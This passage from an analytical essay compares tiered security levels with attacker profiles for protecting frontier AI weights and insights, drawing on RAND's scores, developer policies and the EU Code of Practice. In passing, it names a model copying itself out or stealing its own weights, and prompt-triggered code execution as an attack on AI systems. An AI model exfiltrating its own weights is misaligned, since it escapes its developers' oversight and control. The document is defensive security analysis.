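Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but outsiders can't easily tell how well these work. Describing the partners' employees by their attributes could have avoided part of the dispute. A cloud provider's technician has physical reach and perhaps some access, however the policy classifies them. The developer would then have to explain which control stops the technician from copying the weights.

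### What changed in Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead of meeting a fixed level. The model's capabilities determine which attackers this argument must cover.

| What the model can do | Attackers the argument should cover |
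|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups |
| Fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Everyone up to groups backed by leading states, and insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive |

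The last row covers insiders with access to the weights, who were previously excluded. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Its own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic has also begun two research projects it calls "moonshots".

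The policy still uses RAND's levels as a guide. For models that automate AI research, it suggests security roughly in line with SL4, even though RAND expects SL4 to stop leading states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones. It also lets a developer leave out attackers bound by a credible safety regime. A ranking of attackers by resources can't represent that exception, but a developer could misuse the exception by too readily accepting regimes as credible.

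Tying attackers to particular harms can leave gaps. A commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the policy has no threshold for offensive hacking, even though hacking ability drove the most changes in the report. A thief might want a model because it is good at hacking.

### Other developers and the European code

Google DeepMind relies more on tiers. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mostly describes protections, such as layered defences, access controls and audits, instead of naming the attackers they should stop.

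The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to say which attackers their security is meant to stop. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign up must set a "Security Goal". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the goal must name these attackers, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects.

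That prevents a company from leaving out insiders altogether, but "insider" can mean different things, as the ASL-3 standard showed. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the measures a company needs depend on its Security Goal. A company could therefore save money by defining insiders narrowly in that goal.

The code also has some fixed requirements, and ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists four that concern insiders: background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, checks for tampering with training data, and, to guard against the model itself as a possible insider, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

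### A standard for the most capable attackers

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that aims to make SL5, RAND's highest security level, achievable by 2028 or 2029 (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The acknowledgments in its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, though that doesn't mean they endorse it. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware. The task force hopes a developer who prepares early could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

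Thiergart and colleagues take their attacker directly from RAND's top category, but they still need a different control for almost every attribute. They keep the weights in a "weight enclave" that runs only tested and signed code, inside a network with no outside connections. These restrictions raise the skill an intruder needs. To guard against insiders, they require two people for operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group. Nobody may enter the most secure areas alone.

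A developer who meets the whole standard wouldn't need a profile to decide which attackers to stop first, but parts of the standard still depend on the threat. The building requirements are different for a developer worried about sabotage and stolen research as well as stolen weights and keys.

A private company may be unable to counter some attributes. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, because it lacks a government's powers to investigate people. They also don't yet include specific measures against an AI model that tries to steal its own weights, though many of the defences against states would help.

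### Harder to audit and easier to bend

An auditor can check whether a developer meets a tier by using a published list of measures. With a profile, the auditor must also decide whether the developer has described its attackers correctly, which takes more judgement and may depend on secret intelligence. Two profiles may be impossible to compare if one developer plans for patient outsiders and the other for bribed employees.

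Anthropic acknowledges that replacing levels with arguments has a similar problem, because developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects more bluntly that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one. Anthropic prefers to have third parties judge the arguments. That would help only if the reviewers see enough detail and don't depend on the developer for their income.

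Tiers don't prevent convenient exclusions either. RAND's SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, and a company can say it has reached SL2 without mentioning this. Anthropic's explicit list at least gave critics something to object to. I think this is an advantage of profiles, but only if developers publish them and use words like "insider" in the same way.

### A separate level for each kind of protection

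IEC 62443, a series of standards for the control systems that run factories and power grids, takes an approach between a tier and a profile. The IEC, the international body that publishes the series, explains that an operator divides a system into zones (groups of equipment) and conduits (the communications between them), then sets target security levels according to the risk.

The standard has seven families of requirements, listed in Microchip's *How to Comply to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2*, and an operator can set a separate level from 0 to 4 for each. These levels aren't the same as RAND's. The following is an invented example of the targets an AI developer might choose.

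| Family of requirements | Weight storage | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 4 | 2 |
| Use control (what each user may do) | 4 | 2 |
| System integrity | 4 | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | 4 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | 4 | 1 |
| Timely response to events | 3 | 2 |
| Resource availability | 1 | 3 |

If the weight storage had a single security level, it would need level 4 for everything, including availability, and the developer would pay to keep it running during almost any attack. A separate level for availability can be set lower to avoid that expense, because a day offline does much less harm than a stolen model.

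The targets are also easier to audit than a free-form profile. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* describes how the operator sets a target, buys components rated by the level they can achieve, and then checks whether the finished system meets the target. Each family has its own level, and the system has to reach the target in every one, so level 4 in confidentiality can't make up for level 1 in authentication.

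But IEC 62443 still puts attackers on one scale. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* describes the attacker at each level by skills, motivation, means and resources, which broadly rise together from one level to the next. An unskilled employee with full access fits this scale as badly as it fits RAND's. The seven families also correspond to kinds of protection rather than attacker attributes, and none specifically covers guards, legal orders or patience.

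An AI standard could keep the structure and replace the families with the attributes in the first table. A regulator could set a minimum for each attribute. For patience, the minimum might be that copying the smallest useful version of the weights takes at least two years. For a 500-gigabyte version, that means a transfer limit of about 0.7 gigabytes a day, which an auditor could measure.

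## Do the resources of leading states make a ranking good enough?

If the most dangerous attackers were strong in every attribute, a regulator wouldn't need a separate minimum for each one, and a developer could prepare for a leading state and expect the same defences to stop nearly everyone else. Much of this argument is right, but the evidence supports it better for the weakest and strongest attackers than for those in between.

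### The case for keeping tiers

Leading states have money, skill, time, agents and legal power all at once. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk about the RAND study, Lahav and Nevo cite intelligence community interviewees who believe more than 100,000 hackers work directly for the Chinese state. In 2020 the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and another $2.6 billion for training, according to Nevo and colleagues.

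These states can also acquire what they lack. The disgruntled engineer in the invented example had more access than the state service, but that advantage may be temporary, because a real service could bribe or threaten such an engineer, or get one of its own people hired. RAND's experts gave each of these methods a better than 80 percent chance of success in an OC5 operation against an average technology company.

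States may also have methods that nobody outside government knows about. Lahav and Nevo give the example of reading information from the electromagnetic radiation that computers and other digital equipment give off. Van Eck published the technique in 1985, but many states had been using it since the Second World War. A developer can't put an unknown method in an attack tree, but it can add layers of defence that might still stop one, and RAND's higher security levels require more layers. If each layer independently stopped half of all attacks, SL3's two layers would let through 25 percent and SL5's eight would let through 0.4 percent.

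Defences against a state often work against weaker attackers too. At the fourth level, for example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments with separate encryption, so that an agent who gets a job at the company can reach only one area. The same barrier limits a dishonest employee with no link to a state. More generally, when caps are nested, a defence that works against the strongest possible member of a tier also works against everybody below it.

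Finally, governments need a short vocabulary. Lahav and Nevo explain that a policymaker without technical expertise can tell a developer at SL3 (broadly, protection against non-state attackers) to aim for SL5 because the concern is China. That conversation would be much harder with seven scores for each of twenty attackers.

These arguments work best for a developer that has already reached the top level. Nevo and colleagues generally recommend having mature controls at one level before investing in the next, and insiders don't enter the threat model until the third level. But they also list insider threat programmes and giving fewer people access to the weights among the urgent priorities for every frontier developer. A company that looks only at the levels may therefore start defending against insiders later than RAND advises.

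### What RAND's 38 rows of scores show

RAND's feasibility scores are the most detailed public attempt to compare the five categories method by method. The table gives seven of the 38 rows and two summaries of the whole set, in which a method counts as feasible if it scores above 1.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people into helping) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
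| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion (threatening people into helping) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration or security policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Finding flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Feasible methods, out of 38 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
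| Average score over all 38 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The scores appear to strongly favour a ranking. No attack method's score falls as attackers move up the ranking, and the average score rises at every step. An amateur can feasibly use ten of the 38 methods and a top-priority state operation can use all of them, so a ranking is enough to tell those two apart.

The ranking is less informative in the middle of the scale, where OC3 and OC4 have the same score in 14 of the 38 rows, including social engineering, bribery and extortion. According to these scores, a developer worried about a bribed employee has about as much to fear from a criminal syndicate as from a standard intelligence operation with ten times the budget.

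OC4 and OC5 also tie in 14 rows, but nine of those ties are at the maximum score of 5. That score covers everything from just over 80 percent to certainty, so the scale may be too short to show the difference. Only two of the ties between OC3 and OC4 are at 5. The rest of those ties could still hide some difference, because each point covers a range of 20 percentage points and RAND rounded the scores.

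Some rows do separate the categories sharply. Candidate placement and getting past the physical controls on who can enter a building both score 1, 3 and 5 for OC3, OC4 and OC5. Between OC3 and OC5, the average score rises by 1.2 points for the 15 ordinary hacking methods, but by 2.2 points for the 12 that involve physical access or human sources. The state's lead over a syndicate is therefore greatest where it can use agents and force, which is also where the experts disagreed most.

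The relative ease of different methods also changes from one category to another. Prompt-triggered code execution means giving a model an input that makes the system around it run the attacker's code. It scores higher than finding flaws in machine-learning software at OC2 (3 against 2) but lower at OC5 (4 against 5). Single-point differences like these may not mean much, but others are larger. At OC3, exploiting a badly configured system scores 3, while candidate placement, which means getting somebody hired by the developer, scores 1. At OC5, candidate placement scores 5 and exploiting a badly configured system scores 3. A developer that ordered its work by what a syndicate would do might leave checks on new employees until last, even though candidate placement is one of the easiest methods for a leading state.

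All of this is consistent with the ranking, because OC5 still scores at least as high as OC3 on every method. But a developer can't work out what to fix first from an attacker's rank alone, and has to look at the scores for each method.

### Why the scores can't prove the ordering

The scores never fall because the categories are cumulative by definition. Experts who applied the definitions consistently couldn't have rated OC4 below OC3 on anything. This pattern would be evidence if the experts had scored descriptions of actual groups without knowing where RAND had ranked them.

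OC3 causes a further problem because each of its scores describes whichever member is best at that method. Bribery and extortion both jump from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3, the largest single steps in the table. The hundredfold rise in the budget limit could explain the jump, but so could the first appearance of employees, since a willing employee doesn't need to be bribed. Readers can't tell from the published scores how much of the increase comes from each.

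Suppose RAND had split the OC3 column in two, one for the syndicate and one for the insider. In this invented example, the syndicate might score 4 for finding zero-days and 1 for reaching a server in person, while the insider scored 1 and 3. Each would be better than the other at one task, but the combined column would still show 4 and 3, as RAND's does, and look like one attacker who is fairly good at both.

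Other features of the scores may understate how far ahead the states are. The scores are for a target with roughly SL1 protection, and two attackers who can both get through weak defences may do very differently against strong ones. RAND also scored each method separately and did not analyse an attacker's ability to combine them. Small differences in score grow when a theft takes several steps. If a theft takes three, an attacker with a 70 percent chance at each step (the midpoint of score 4) will complete it 34 percent of the time, while one with a 90 percent chance (the midpoint of score 5) will complete it 73 percent of the time.

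Insiders benefit from the same arithmetic. An employee who needs only one step, with a 50 percent chance of completing it, is more likely to succeed than an outsider who needs three steps at 70 percent each. The number of steps depends on where an attacker starts, which a score for each method doesn't reflect.

### Amateurs can steal ideas more easily than weights

RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, gives a ranking less support. Its experts judged several methods feasible for all five categories of attacker, including OC1. These methods involve exposed passwords and keys, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and compromised software suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that they succeed mainly because of mistakes by the defender's staff or gaps in its procedures, so the attacker doesn't need much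 technical skill.

The two studies differ most on software suppliers. In 2024 the experts gave an amateur the lowest score for compromising code that the target builds into its own software. In 2026 attacks through software suppliers scored highly for every category of attacker, because almost all AI development relies on open-source software anybody can try to tamper with. Compromising a hardware supplier was still much harder for OC1 and OC2. The change may reflect a real increase in risk, but the 2026 study also used different experts, collected their ratings differently and considered a different thing to protect.

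Insights are easier to steal than weights because many of them are small. A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from overhearing a phone call. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Insights also end up on laptops, in shared documents and in the memories of people who later change jobs, whereas a developer can keep the weights on a few guarded servers.

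Resources matter much more after the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a hypothetical theft of the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model using people's judgements of its answers) before researchers published them. The thief wouldn't have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it had the resources to train. When insights are stolen, then, an attacker's rank may be a better guide to who can use them than to who can take them, and a weak thief can also sell them to a strong buyer.

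The findings don't carry over directly to weights, since an amateur who finds an exposed password still needs several more steps to copy a large file. But they show that a ranking's value depends on what the developer is protecting. RAND partly accepts this, since the 2026 study lets a developer choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

### How many states have the full set of attributes?

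The case for tiers relies on states that have every capability at once, but there may not be many of them. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) points out that over 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, and at least a dozen more plan to. Few states actively carry out cyber operations, however, and *No shortcuts* (Nakayama, 2023), a review of Smeets's book on the subject, gives the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples.

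Max Smeets of ETH Zurich argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that states struggle to build such a force. He divides what they need into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. A government with money can buy some exploits and servers fairly quickly, but it probably needs longer to train experienced staff and get them to work well together. Lawfare's review notes his emphasis on human talent.

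A wealthy state with a new cyber command could have strong legal powers at home but few people who can break into servers abroad. Its legal powers would exceed OC3, but its hacking ability would fall short of OC4.

Smeets's argument applies less well to theft. The American University's *Book Review* describes his subject as the practical limits on "cyber effect operations", which aim to disrupt or damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), introducing a discussion of the book, observed that even the top states struggle to turn cyber capabilities into battlefield victories, as Russia found in Ukraine. Stealing a model is espionage, and Lawfare's reviewer thinks states are very well organised for some kinds of espionage. A state may therefore be able to copy a model's weights even if it can't switch off an enemy's power grid during a war.

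### What national cyber power indices show

An index that scores many countries on several abilities might show whether those abilities rise together. The best known is the National Cyber Power Index from Harvard's Belfer Center, which covers 30 countries. The Center's *About the China Cyber Policy Initiative* describes an edition that used 27 indicators of capability and 32 of intent. It states that there is "no single measure of cyber power", though the Center still publishes an overall ranking.

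The United States and China rank first and second overall, but they lead in different areas. SecureWorld reports that the United States ranked first for offence, intelligence and influence over international norms. China ranked first for defence, followed by the Netherlands and France, with the United States fourth. Both countries are strong in most areas, which is consistent with the case for tiers.

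States lower in the ranking can be strong in one ability and weak in others. According to The Record's *Harvard researchers say these countries have the greatest cybersecurity skills*, Iran scored high for offence but came seventh from the bottom overall, because it had some of the lowest scores for surveillance, defence and norms. North Korea was in the middle on most measures. Eric Rosenbach, the Belfer Center's co-director, said that many people would assume North Korea had high overall cyber power because they saw it as a serious threat, but that it was weak in many key areas.

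The overall ranking would mislead a developer worried about theft. Iran's poor defences don't make it less able to steal a model, and a thief doesn't need influence over international norms. North Korea stole $1.5 billion from Bybit despite its middling scores. A developer would do better to use the separate scores for offence and intelligence instead of the total.

The index also mixes what countries can do with what they want to do. Russia overtook Britain for third place in the 2022 edition, which the Belfer Center attributed largely to Russia showing more intent and capability in areas such as espionage and destructive attacks. Australia rose from tenth to fifth in two years, according to SecureWorld's *Top 30 National Cyber Power Index* (2022). A country can publish a new strategy much faster than it can train hackers, so a jump like that may not reflect a large gain in skill.

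These results suggest that attributes are closely linked among the very strongest states and less closely among the rest. They can't provide a correlation for attackers in general, because the Belfer Center leaves out non-state actors such as syndicates, lone hackers and disloyal employees, whose profiles are the most likely to be uneven. Even a high correlation among states might not make a ranking good enough, since in the simple model with seven attributes a third of pairs had no natural order at a correlation of 0.9.

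### What holds back the strongest states

Even a state with every attribute can't use all of them against every target. The Pentagon's $3.7 billion for 2020 would have paid for fewer than four operations at OC5's limit of $1 billion, or 370 at OC4's limit of $10 million. The comparison is rough because the figure doesn't cover all American agencies, an OC5 operation lasts for years, and a state can use the same tools many times. But it shows why top-priority operations are rare. Nevo and colleagues cite a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. To include an AI developer among those targets, the agencies would have had to choose it over others.

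States also have to protect their tools. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it against many targets, but each use risks exposing the flaw and making it useless against the rest. The agency may therefore try a well-known method first and save the flaw for something more important. A state that is sensitive to attribution may also rule out other methods, such as an armed break-in. As a result, a state may use much less than its full capability in a particular attack, while a small group with one target and little to lose can use everything it has.

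Large organisations can also hinder their own operations. An agency may need approval from lawyers and diplomats, or have to share its best people with a rival department. Secrecy makes such problems hard to measure. The page for Hear This Idea's interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* notes that past cyber operations often look messier and less successful than media coverage suggests. Intelligence agencies have also failed to keep their own secrets. Lahav and Nevo mention that US National Security Agency tools have leaked several times.

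RAND's scale can accommodate these limits, since a low-effort attack by a leading state goes into a lower category. But the developer then has to guess how much the state wants its model, and can't work that out from an estimate of the state's resources.

### Where a ranking works, and what would settle the rest

A ranking works well for comparing an amateur who has no access with a top-priority state operation, because the gap is so large that any sensible weighting of the attributes puts the state first. A government can also use a ranking to say roughly how much protection a model needs, as long as the developer then looks at individual methods to decide what to build.

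A ranking by resources works much less well between OC2 and OC4, where a developer may face syndicates, patient groups with little money, and states with strong legal powers but few hackers. The scores for OC3 and OC4 are often the same, and the indices suggest that middle-ranking states have uneven abilities. It is least useful for insiders, because the danger they pose depends mainly on what they have permission to do.

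Nobody has yet collected the data that would show how serious these failures are. The easiest improvement would be to repeat RAND's exercise with separate columns for syndicates and insiders, which would add 38 scores. Researchers could also write descriptions of real attackers, remove the names and any mention of tiers, and ask experts to score each attribute separately. They could then count how many pairs of attackers have a natural order. The sample would have to include failed and obscure attackers, because a list of famous ones leaves out most of those who are weak in every attribute.

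Incident records would provide a harder test. For both failed and successful attacks, developers and cloud companies could record what access the attacker started with, how many attempts it made, how long it stayed and which route it took. Researchers could use some of the cases to build both a ranking and a set of profiles, then see which better predicts the routes in the remaining cases. If the profiles predicted routes no better than the ranking, they wouldn't be worth the extra work.

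The two publicly known leaks of leading models are far too few for this, so for now the evidence would have to come mostly from exercises. A developer could give one team of testers an employee's account and almost no budget, give another no account but plenty of money and skill, and see how often each copied a dummy file from a well-defended system. The exercise would need many trials. If one team succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and the other in 6 of 20, two equally capable teams would still have about an 11 percent chance of showing a gap at least that large.
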